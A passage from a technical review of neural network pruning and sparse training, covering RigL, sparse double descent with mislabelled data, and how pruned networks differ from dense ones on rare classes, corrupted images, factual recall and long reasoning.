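Evci and colleagues looked for paths from the poor solution where training had settled to the good one. The straight path crossed a region of very high loss, and the loss also rose along the curved paths they found that kept the same mask. When they allowed all weights to become nonzero along the way, they consistently found a path on which the loss fell almost all the way. These results suggest that the missing weights can be useful during training even if the final network does not need them, though the failed searches do not prove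 that no sparse path exists.

Whether a good sparse network exists is therefore a separate question from whether training can find it without a dense start. On ImageNet, pruning produces good networks with 20% of the weights, but ordinary training with a fixed mask often fails to find them. The same difficulty arose in Damadi and Shen's four-parameter example, where a run could settle at the worse of two solutions.

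The second question matters most to someone who wants to save computation. Someone who wants to inspect or verify a network can accept a search that takes a lot of computation, because the finished network doesn't use the random starting values or the deleted weights.

### Letting the mask move

If the missing weights are useful as an escape route, a network could stay sparse throughout training and still benefit from them by changing which weights are nonzero. A 2018 method called SET does this by regularly removing the smallest weights and activating others at random. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer instead choose the new weights using a running average of the gradient, which shows which changes would consistently reduce the loss. After every epoch, they remove the smallest weights in each layer. They then give more of the freed weights to layers where this average is large, and within each layer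 they activate the zero weights with the largest averages.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the density of nonzero weights was raised in steps of five percentage points until the sparse network's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from its dense parent's. VGG16 needed 5–10% of its weights, wide residual networks 20–30%, and AlexNet 35–50%. A figure such as 5% therefore applies to one architecture and one dataset.

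*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, a method that needs less computation. Every 100 steps, it removes the smallest weights and activates the same number of zero weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. The new weights start at zero, so they do not affect the output at first. Unlike iterative hard thresholding, RigL makes the swap even if no zero weight has grown larger than a surviving one. It needs the gradient for all weights only at these updates, which stop about three quarters of the way through training.

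The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50. The dense parent reached 76.8% with the standard number of training steps. The small dense networks have the same number of weights as the sparse ones. The pruning results come from Gale and colleagues.

| Method | Training steps | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | Standard | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Small dense network | Standard | 72.1% | 68.9% |
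| SET | Standard | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | Standard | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Gradual pruning | Standard | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| Gradual pruning | 1.5 times | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Small dense network | 5 times | 73.9% | 71.3% |
| RigL | 5 times | 76.6% | 75.7% |

A sparse network with a random mask that never changes does worse than a small dense network, so sparsity alone does not help. A sparse network with a good mask does clearly better than the small dense one. At 90% sparsity and five times the standard training steps, a network trained with RigL was 4.4 points more accurate than a small dense network of the same size. It also used slightly less computation if the hardware can skip multiplications by zero: 0.52 of the full dense network's total, compared with 0.60 for the small dense network.

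The same RigL network was 1.1 points less accurate than its dense parent. Keeping more weights in the small layers raised RigL's accuracy to 76.4% at 90% sparsity and 77.1% at 80%, the latter slightly above the parent's. But the 77.1% network took about twice as much computation to train as the parent, which had trained for only the standard number of steps. All these figures are averages over 1,000 classes, which can hide losses in individual classes.

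Evci and colleagues also started RigL from a poor solution that training with a fixed mask had reached. RigL reached a better one, while further training with the fixed mask did not. So on ImageNet, training can find good sparse networks without a dense start if the mask can change and training lasts longer. On a small language model that predicts text one character at a time, however, RigL did better than the other sparse training methods but did not match pruning from a dense network.

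*BARTER* (2026), which tests a newer method on two image datasets, found RigL to be the best of the sparse methods at 10% density.

### Beyond 95% sparsity

Accuracy falls more quickly when very few weights are left. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) lists ResNet-50 accuracies on ImageNet of up to 72.4% at 95.3% sparsity, 70.0% at 98.0% and 66.8% at 98.9%. The methods used different training lengths and learning rates, so small differences between their results mean little. On the easier CIFAR-100 task, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% at 90% sparsity, 75.7% at 95% and 74.0% at 98% with one of the methods in *ZO-SAM* (2026), compared with 78.4% for the dense network.

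*Pushing the Limits of Sparsity* (2024) describes ways to keep ResNets from collapsing at 99.9% to 99.99% sparsity, including one that varies the sparsity during training. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) restricts the nonzero weights to diagonals and outperforms RigL on ImageNet at up to 99.99% sparsity. Large language models have been harder to prune, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that they can remain functional at 90% sparsity. It attributes the earlier limit to pruning them in one pass after training, not to the models themselves.

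One cause of the collapse is broken paths between input and output. *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a neuron that could receive 512 connections has about half a connection on average, so many neurons receive none. Even a nonzero weight is useless if no signal from the input reaches it or if its own signal never reaches the output.

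They trained such networks on CIFAR-100 at 99.9% sparsity with a method that removes the smallest weights and adds new ones at random. By the end, only 48% of the nonzero weights were on a complete path from input to output, or 19% when every layer started with the same density. They then changed the method to remove disconnected weights first and favour new weights that complete a path, which raised the share from 48% to over 98%. The right label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 35.3% of the test images, up from 20.9%. At 99% sparsity, where nearly all the nonzero weights were already connected, the change made almost no difference.

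Pasande and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, a larger image network, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top three. Guessing would score 3%. The dense version scored 66.3%, and the best sparse versions scored 71.9% at 99% sparsity, 61.1% at 99.9% and 13.6% at 99.99%. The 99% sparse version did better than the dense one, but the dense one was weak. The dense ResNet-50 in *ZO-SAM* put the right label first for 78.4% of the images in the same dataset.

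Broken paths also reduce how much of a network needs explaining, because a weight that is not on a complete path cannot carry information about the input to the output. In the network where only 19% of the nonzero weights were connected, the nonzero count was about five times the number of weights that could carry this information.

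## Pruning when some training labels are wrong

In the pruning experiments above, test accuracy held steady or rose slightly at first, and then fell. But when some of the training labels were wrong, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Sparse Double Descent* that removing weights first lowered test accuracy, then raised it, and finally made it collapse.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model grows. Adding weights at first helps the model capture the pattern in the data, but a model with too many also fits the noise in its training set, including any errors. By this reasoning, pruning an oversized network should reduce overfitting, as Le Cun and colleagues hoped in 1989.

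But many modern networks have more weights than training examples, fit all of them perfectly and still do well on new data. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a fuller curve, now called double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the network grows. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training example. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), later work found that wrong labels make the peak higher.

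A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the right output is always 0, but the labels of 20 training examples contain random errors with a variance of 1. The model multiplies each of p independent, normally distributed inputs by a weight and adds the products. If several settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, training that starts with all weights at zero leads to the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. The average squared error on new examples is then p/(19 − p) for up to 18 weights, and 20/(p − 21) for 22 or more.

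| Weights | 5 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits all 20 examples exactly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test error | 0.36 | 1.1 | 18 | 20 | 2.2 | 0.25 |

With 22 weights, the model can only just reproduce the 20 errors, and usually needs some very large weights to do it. With 100, it can spread the same errors over many small weights, which have little effect on new inputs. This example contains nothing to learn, so the first descent is missing.

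Pruning moves a network from right to left in the table. But a pruned network comes from a larger trained one, so it may not behave like a network that was small from the start of training.

### Pruning networks trained on corrupted labels

He and colleagues trained LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels, in most runs by shuffling the labels of randomly chosen images. In other runs they changed labels to a similar class, such as cat to dog, or to the next class in the list.

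In each round of pruning, He and colleagues removed 20% of the remaining weights, choosing those with the smallest magnitude, those with the smallest product of weight and gradient, or a random selection. They then retrained the network, usually with the lottery ticket procedure, which returns the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training. They also tried continuing from the trained values, with either a low learning rate or the original schedule, and starting again from new random values. They ran each experiment five times on MNIST and three times on the other datasets.

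The same pattern appeared with all three pruning rules and all the retraining methods. He and colleagues divide it into four phases.

| Phase | Sparsity | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Low | Similar to the dense network | Similar to the dense network |
| Critical | Often a narrow range | Still high, about to drop | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Generally above 90% | Lower | Rises to a peak |
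| Collapsed | Close to 100% | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network that gave every training image its true label would score about 80% on the training set. A score near 100% means that it has memorised the wrong labels too. In the critical phase, the network still memorises them, but with fewer weights, and the linear model suggests why this could harm its other predictions. In the sweet phase, too few weights remain to memorise every exception, and the first ones the network loses are mostly wrong labels.

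With more corrupted labels, the critical phase began at lower sparsity, since fitting them takes more weights. The sweet phase moved to higher sparsity.

Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) repeated the experiment in *DSD²* with a ResNet-18 of 11.1 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, and reported where accuracy on held-out images was highest.

| Wrong labels | Best accuracy | Sparsity | Approximate nonzero count | Phase |
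|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.7% | 86.6% | 1.5 million | Light |
| 12.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% | 1.5 million | Light |
| 15% | 87.0% | 99.8% | 21,000 | Sweet |
| 20% | 85.7% | 99.8% | 21,000 | Sweet |
| 50% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 13,000 | Sweet |

As the share of wrong labels rises from 12.5% to 15%, the number of nonzero weights in the most accurate network drops about seventyfold, while its accuracy barely changes. The plot of accuracy against the number of nonzero weights has two peaks of similar height, and a small change in the data can change which is higher. The best sparsity is therefore unstable here, and reporting it alone would hide that a network with 21,000 nonzero weights does nearly as well as, or better than, one with 1.5 million.

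The network's starting size matters too. With half the labels wrong, Quétu and Tartaglione saw no dip in a small convolutional network of 26,000 weights, only a rise followed by a collapse. The dip appeared as they made the network deeper or wider.

### Distance from the starting weights

He and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on how far training moves the weights from their starting values. Earlier studies had found that the weights must move a long way for a network to memorise wrong labels. He and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original dense network's starting weights and the final sparse weights, counting each deleted weight as zero.

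On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest and shrank as accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100, the distance also shrank in the sweet phase, but in the critical phase it was no greater than for the dense network. A possible reason is that distance is an imperfect measure of what a ReLU network has learned. Doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the distance but not the network's outputs.

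The measure has another weakness at high sparsity, because each deleted weight adds its starting value to the distance, however little the remaining weights have moved. If every weight were deleted, the distance would equal the length of the vector of starting weights. He and colleagues present their account as a correlation and leave a proof to future work.

He and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that pruning leads to flat minima. These are regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and they often go with good generalisation. The team took trained sparse networks, restored the deleted weights with a starting value of zero and continued training at a low learning rate. A network in a broad flat region should have stayed near its sparse solution. Instead, the highly sparse networks moved away from theirs and overfitted severely. The training loss fell all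 along the straight line from the sparse solution to the new one, so the sparse solution was not a minimum once all the weights could change. The new solutions were also sharper than the original dense network's.

Evci and colleagues found that extra weights let training on ImageNet escape poor sparse solutions. When some labels are wrong, this escape is harmful, because the lower training loss comes partly from fitting the wrong labels.

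Wrong labels also change the lottery ticket results. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, a pruned network given new random starting values sometimes had much better test accuracy than the rewound "winning ticket" with the same mask. Both went through the same phases, but the network with new values reached them at lower sparsity, so it could be in its sweet phase while the ticket was still in its critical phase at the same sparsity. But Quétu and Tartaglione found that new values did worse on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels.

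### Longer training or fewer weights?

A pruned network has fewer weights than its parent and has usually trained for much longer. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They trained dense networks for as long as the pruned ones, on the same repeated learning-rate schedule, without removing any weights. They also trained progressively narrower dense networks for the standard time. The table shows test error for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with the best pruned, longer-trained or narrower network in each case.

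| Wrong labels | Dense | Dense, trained longer | Narrower dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 26.8% | 25.3% |

Longer training accounts for nearly all of pruning's benefit when the network learns from the original labels, but for little of it when many labels are wrong. Most of the benefit then comes from having fewer weights, and a narrower dense network gets most of that too. Pruning therefore acts here as regularisation, which means limiting how closely a network fits its training data, and setting weights to zero is only one way to do this. The pruned network still scores one to two points higher than the narrow one, but it also trained for longer.

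The training losses suggest that pruning mainly stopped the network from fitting the mislabelled images. With 15% wrong labels, the average loss on those images was 0.06 in the dense network and 3.28 in the best pruned one, which correspond to typical probabilities of 94% and 4% for the wrong label. On the correctly labelled images, the loss rose only from 0.03 to 0.31, so the typical probability of the right label fell from about 97% to 73%.

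Jin and colleagues then removed every training image that a pruned network misclassified and trained a dense network on the rest. With the pruned network at the best sparsity for this filtering, the dense network's test error was 8.8%, 10.1% and 17.8% for the three levels of corruption, well below the pruned network's. So when some labels are wrong, a sparse network can generalise better than its dense parent but worse than a dense network trained on cleaner data. Pruning helped to identify the bad examples, but the final network did not need to be sparse.

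Random pruning gave lower test error than magnitude pruning in 9 of 13 experiments with corrupted labels. Rewinding the surviving weights to their values from early in training also often helped. For a small network on MNIST with 15% wrong labels, it reduced the best test error from 10.0% to 4.4%. One plausible reason is that the trained values encode the wrong labels, and rewinding discards those values.

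### Attempts to remove the dip

If the dip comes from memorising errors, stronger regularisation might prevent it. Quétu and Milovanović (2023), in *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent*, tried penalising the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. In a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, a strong enough penalty removed the dip. In ResNet-18 the dip remained, and raising the penalty further only made the network worse.

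Even in the transformer, the strong penalty produced a less accurate and less sparse network than the usual weak one. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, it gave 71.5% accuracy at 86.6% sparsity, while pruning all the way with the weak penalty gave 74.5% at 99.3% sparsity but took more than twice the computation. Above 90% sparsity, accuracy with the strong penalty was very poor and could fall to the level of guessing. Quétu and Tartaglione also tried dropout, extra data augmentation and a penalty on absolute weight values in ResNet-18, but none of these removed the dip.

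Distillation, which trains a "student" network partly on the labels and partly on the output probabilities of a trained "teacher", worked better. Quétu and Tartaglione used a ResNet-18 teacher and a student with 4.9 million weights. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the student's best accuracy without a teacher was 74.5%. A dense teacher raised it to 81.5% and a pruned one to 86.9%, in both cases with the student at 99.3% sparsity and no dip in accuracy. They report that distillation reduced training computation by about 25%, not counting the teacher. With the teacher included, the total was 23% lower than for pruning the student alone if the teacher was dense, but 70% higher if it was pruned.

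*SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning with a search for flat minima. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and uses the gradient there to update the original weights. The paper compares it with a similar pruning method that does not look for flatness, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels wrong.

| Sparsity | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
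|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the search for flatness | 77.0% | 76.2% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| With it | 90.6% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

Lee and colleagues see sparse double descent in the first row and none in the second. The initial drop of 0.8 points is about as large as the variation between runs, so the rise at 90% is the clearer evidence. They tested no sparsity below 70%, so they could have missed a dip there. The difference between the rows is much larger than either the drop or the rise, and supports their conclusion that sparsity alone is a poor remedy for wrong labels.

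This does not contradict He and colleagues. They showed that ordinary pruning does not work by finding flat minima, whereas Lee and colleagues looked for flat minima deliberately.

### Clean labels and human mistakes

He et al. saw no clear double descent when they pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR without corrupting any labels. They suggest any dip may be too small to distinguish from random variation, or too narrow to show up at the sparsities most studies test. Quétu and Tartaglione found no double descent on ImageNet, which their networks were too small to fit perfectly, or on a set of 1,020 flower photographs, which their networks overfit.

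The dip also appeared without artificial corruption, on a version of CIFAR-100 whose labels included mistakes by paid human annotators. Standard datasets contain some errors too. Jin and colleagues found a 5 labelled as a 3 among the MNIST images whose training loss rose most after pruning. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network pruned to 99.1% sparsity still had lower test error than the dense network, although it fitted the training set less well. This is consistent with it ignoring some bad labels, but most of the affected images were unusual examples of their class rather than mislabelled.

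### When to stop pruning

A common way to choose a sparsity is to prune until held-out accuracy drops. This rule stops too early if accuracy dips and then rises again. In Quétu and Tartaglione's experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, a student network trained without a teacher met the stopping condition after two rounds of pruning, at 36% sparsity and 60.2% accuracy. Further pruning produced a network with 74.5% accuracy at 99.6% sparsity. Stopping at the first drop would have left about 3.1 million nonzero weights, compared with about 19,000 in the more accurate network.

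Continuing to the end took ten times as much computation. To avoid some of that, Quétu and Tartaglione track an entropy that measures how evenly the training images are split between those that activate a neuron and those that don't. Averaged over neurons, it stayed roughly constant through the dip and fell once the network could no longer fit all its training labels. They propose ignoring drops in accuracy until the entropy has fallen to, say, 80% of its original value.

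Stopping each training run early is another option. When He and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy at any epoch, not just the last, the dip almost disappeared. They needed the test labels to identify that epoch, so in practice early stopping requires a separate set of images with reliable labels.

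## What equal test accuracy can hide

A pruned network and the dense network it came from can have the same test accuracy and still get different examples right. Accuracy is an average, so gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. This matters to anyone who relies on the pruned network for a particular kind of input or studies it to learn about the dense one.

### Images on which pruned and dense networks disagree

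Any two networks disagree on some images by chance, because training involves random choices. To reduce this effect, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 dense networks and 30 pruned ones at each sparsity. For every test image, they found the most common label from each group and counted a disagreement if the two labels differed. The method does not need the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

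The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with magnitude pruning during training. A class counts as changed if its accuracy shifted significantly relative to overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Disagreements, out of 50,000 images | Changed classes, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |
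| 90% | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |

The figures at 30% sparsity are close to what chance would produce. With a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as changed even if pruning had no effect. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks whose weights they had only rounded from 32 bits to 16, which barely affects accuracy, and found 2,019 disagreements and 58 changed classes. The counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are far higher.

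At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 2,000 images, but the most common label changed on more than 5,000. Many of those changes did not reduce accuracy, because a dense network labelled only 40% of these images correctly. Among the classes that changed, those that got worse lost far more accuracy on average than the others gained.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones the pruned and dense networks classified differently. Of the images classified differently, 44% required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. The images classified differently were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). So pruning mostly changes how networks classify difficult images, some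 of which have no single correct label.

A pruned network resembles the dense network it came from more than a separately trained dense network does. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) kept only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to a dense network's decision and blanked out the rest. Networks pruned from it could still classify these images confidently, but a separately trained dense network of the same type could not. The resemblance weakened as the researchers removed more weights.

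### How a rare class can lose ten points

In the following invented example, a test set of 10,000 images includes 100 from one rare class.

| | Images | Dense network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common classes | 9,900 | 8,920 right (90.1%) | 8,930 right (90.2%) |
| Rare class | 100 | 80 right (80%) | 70 right (70%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 right (90%) | 9,000 right (90%) |

Accuracy on the rare class falls by ten points, but a gain of a tenth of a point on the common classes hides the loss completely. If we instead average the two percentages in each column, so that both groups count equally, the score falls from 85.1% to 80.1%.

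Real medical classifiers show a similar pattern. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) reports that chest X-ray classifiers could lose up to 60% of their weights before overall performance dropped. A disease's frequency in the data strongly predicted when and how badly pruning affected performance on it, and performance on the rarest diseases fell most. That paper tested only magnitude pruning. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found the same tendency with several methods, although individual classes deviated from it. The later paper suggests that networks learn common diseases through many redundant features and rare ones through only a few, which pruning can more easily destroy.

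Changes can also cancel within a class. If 300 images in the example go from right to wrong and 300 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 6% of the answers have changed in correctness. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and proposes reporting them for compressed language models.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, at least 7.2% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. That model's weights had been rounded (quantised) rather than removed. Exact ties are also more likely on such a short test.

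### Corrupted images

All the tests so far use images similar to the training data. Hooker and colleagues also added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the ImageNet test images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 5% of its original value on clean images, by 8% (from 69.5% to 64.1%) on brightened images, and by 40% (from 42.2% to 25.3%) on images with impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values.

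Liebenwein and colleagues measured how far they could prune a network before its error rose more than half a percentage point above the unpruned network's. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, then tested the pruned networks on clean images and on each type of corruption. The table shows the smallest share of weights a network could keep while staying within that limit, and the last column is an average over corruptions.

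| Network | Dataset | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 33% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 19% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 4% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 14% | 36% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 look equally easy to prune on clean images, but VGG16 needs almost ten times as many weights on corrupted ones. With some kinds of noise, ResNet20 could lose almost no weights. However, the half-point limit is strict, and the extra damage was modest. Corruption lowered the pruned ResNet20's accuracy by at most about two points more than the dense one's.

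Other experiments had the opposite result. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) applied six compression methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10, at sparsities from 50% to 95%, and tested them on images with 15 types of corruption.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|
| Prune once after training, then train briefly at a low learning rate | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
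| Prune gradually during one training run | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Prune and retrain repeatedly, rewinding the weights or only the learning rate (two methods) | Moderately higher |
| Search for a good subnetwork among random weights, without training them (two methods) | Often much higher, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy |

The methods that prune in repeated rounds train for much longer than the dense networks in the comparison, which were trained only once. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round takes about 14 rounds to reach 95% sparsity. Jin, Carbin and colleagues found in 2022 that longer training explained nearly all of pruning's benefit on clean data, so it may explain part of this gain too. Longer training is a less likely explanation for the two methods that leave the weights untrained. Diffenderfer and colleagues say it remains unclear why only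 some methods help.

Liebenwein and colleagues also repeated the full learning-rate schedule after every round of pruning, so the choice of method cannot fully explain the conflict with their results. Diffenderfer and colleagues point to the size of the starting network, since small networks such as ResNet20 have less capacity to spare. But VGG16 did much worse than WRN16-8 despite having more weights.

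Some of the conflict may come from how the two teams measured robustness. Suppose a dense network scores 92% on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones, and its pruned version scores 93% and 75.5%. The pruned network is more accurate on corrupted images, the measure that Diffenderfer and colleagues used. But corruption lowers its accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 17 for the dense network, so it does worse on the measure behind the two-point figure above.

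Training on corrupted data can restore some of the lost robustness. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine types of corruption in training, ResNet20 could again lose about 85% of its weights on average. Some corruptions absent from training still caused trouble, even though they were of the same broad kinds as the nine. The researchers advise against any pruning if unexpected changes in the data are likely. By contrast, *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that networks that are sparse throughout training can consistently beat dense ones on corrupted images and videos at 10% to 50% sparsity.

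### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Retraining a large language model after every round of pruning would take enormous computation, so many methods prune a trained model once. SparseGPT and Wanda, two common ones, run a small sample of text through the model and remove weights from each layer while keeping the layer's outputs close to the originals. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights.

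*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) used these methods to compare models' ability to recall facts from training with their ability to use information in the prompt. Its main tests covered four models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The table shows the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

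| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answer questions from a second set from memory | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with the evidence in the prompt | 50% |
| Answer search-engine questions with the evidence in the prompt | 60% |
| Give a made-up answer from the prompt that contradicts the known fact | 70% |
| Learn a linear rule or a small neural network from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% |
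| Learn a decision tree from 32 examples in the prompt | 70% |

The models therefore lost facts well before they lost the ability to use the prompt. The made-up answers are a less clear test of that ability, because a model with a weaker memory of the true answer may be more likely to give the false one. Pruning did raise one model's accuracy on this task by 9.7%.

Smaller dense models showed the same pattern. Within one family of models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on questions answered from memory was more than 5% lower with 13 billion weights than with 30 billion. When the prompt contained the evidence, 6.7 billion weights were enough to avoid a drop that large. The loss of facts therefore seems to come from having fewer nonzero weights, whether the others were set to zero or the network was built smaller. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to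 store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a smaller, reusable set can handle many kinds of learning from the prompt.

They also pruned different parts of a 13-billion-weight model in separate tests. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights harmed factual recall more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. This model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so pruning 60% of them also removed more weights in total. But the two kinds of layer seemed equally important for learning from the prompt, so the number of weights removed is probably not the whole explanation.

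### Reasoning that does not stop

Long calculations can fail in a sparse model even when the prompt contains the necessary information. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which reported that language models can remain functional at 90% sparsity, also tested an 8-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to 28% at 70% sparsity and to almost zero at higher sparsity, while factual recall declined more gradually. At 70%, the model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step.

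Small errors add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. A test with one-word answers could miss most of that decline.

Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering are especially vulnerable to this problem. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several such models and limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. The table shows a 14-billion-weight model's share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of answers it finished.

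| Test | Dense | 50% sparse | 60% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder problems | 88.4% (99.0%) | 82.4% (95.4%) | 67.6% (80.2%) |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 54.2% (87.5%) | 35.8% (63.3%) | 26.7% (39.2%) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 73.2% (90.8%) | 62.4% (75.8%) | 37.6% (46.6%) |

Many of the unfinished answers had fallen into loops. At 60% sparsity, 39% of the unfinished answers on MATH-500 already contained the right answer, typically within the first 2,000 tokens. Raising the token limit to 65,536 barely improved accuracy. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned model the dense model's reasoning, it assigned at least 85% probability to stopping where the dense model had stopped. At 70% sparsity, this probability dropped to 13% or less.

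The paper concludes that much of the damage comes from the sparse model failing to stop rather than failing to reason. Its figures only partly support this. Counting every unfinished MATH-500 answer that contained the right result as correct would raise accuracy at 60% sparsity from 68% to about 75%, still 13 points below the dense model. The paper's method for pushing the model's internal state towards finishing raised average accuracy on the three tests from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the dense model.

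Even when pruning barely reduces a model's accuracy, it can make the model's reasoning longer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost 1.9 points on school mathematics but used 799 tokens per problem instead of 386. It lost 14 points on the harder AIME problems.

The text used to choose which weights to remove also has a large effect on accuracy. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that removing half the weights made reasoning models with 32 and 70 billion weights unusable. But in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), a 1.5-billion-weight model at 50% sparsity scored 36% when the pruning method used general web text and 66% when it used the model's own reasoning. For a model of the same size, *OBC-Prune* (2026) found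 that accuracy fell below 5% between 60% and 70% sparsity with three choices of text, but only at 80% with a fourth. A failure at a given sparsity may therefore be due more to the pruning method than to the number of weights left.

### What retraining recovers

Further training repairs much of the damage caused by removing weights. Researchers often measure this damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), removing half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B raised its perplexity from 5.83 to 8.96. Perplexity rose to 21.58 with the stricter 2:4 pattern, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero so that some chips can skip them.

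In *CAST*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gradually brought models to the 2:4 pattern during further training. Pruning LLaMA2-7B in a single step raised its perplexity from 5.12 to 11.29, whereas their method reached 5.21 after 40 billion tokens. They then fitted a curve to runs of different lengths to estimate how much training would close the remaining gap. The table compares those estimates with the amount of original training and shows accuracy after the longest runs.

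| Model | Original training tokens | Estimated tokens to recover dense perplexity | Average on seven tests, dense and sparse | Trivia from memory, dense and sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 95 billion | 53.4%, 55.7% | 64.2%, 62.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2 trillion | 56 billion | 58.8%, 59.1% | 70.5%, 67.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 15 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 61.9%, 60.4% | 71.7%, 65.8% |

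The estimate for LLaMA3-8B is about 30 times as long as the longest run, so it is much less certain than the others. The fitted curve flattens so quickly that halving the remaining gap to its lowest possible loss takes about 11 times as many tokens.

Both LLaMA2 models improved on average but got worse at trivia. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the new training text, which focused more on the kind of knowledge these tests require. A dense model with the same extra training might have improved more, so the higher averages do not show that the sparse models generalise better. The lower trivia scores are consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that pruning removes facts first.

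The result again depends on whether the comparison counts the tokens used before pruning. *Small LLMs* (2026) removed whole layers from a model trained on 200 billion tokens, then retrained it on 50 billion more. The pruned model did better than a model of the same size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but slightly worse than one trained from scratch on all 250 billion.

### What a claim of equal generalisation should report

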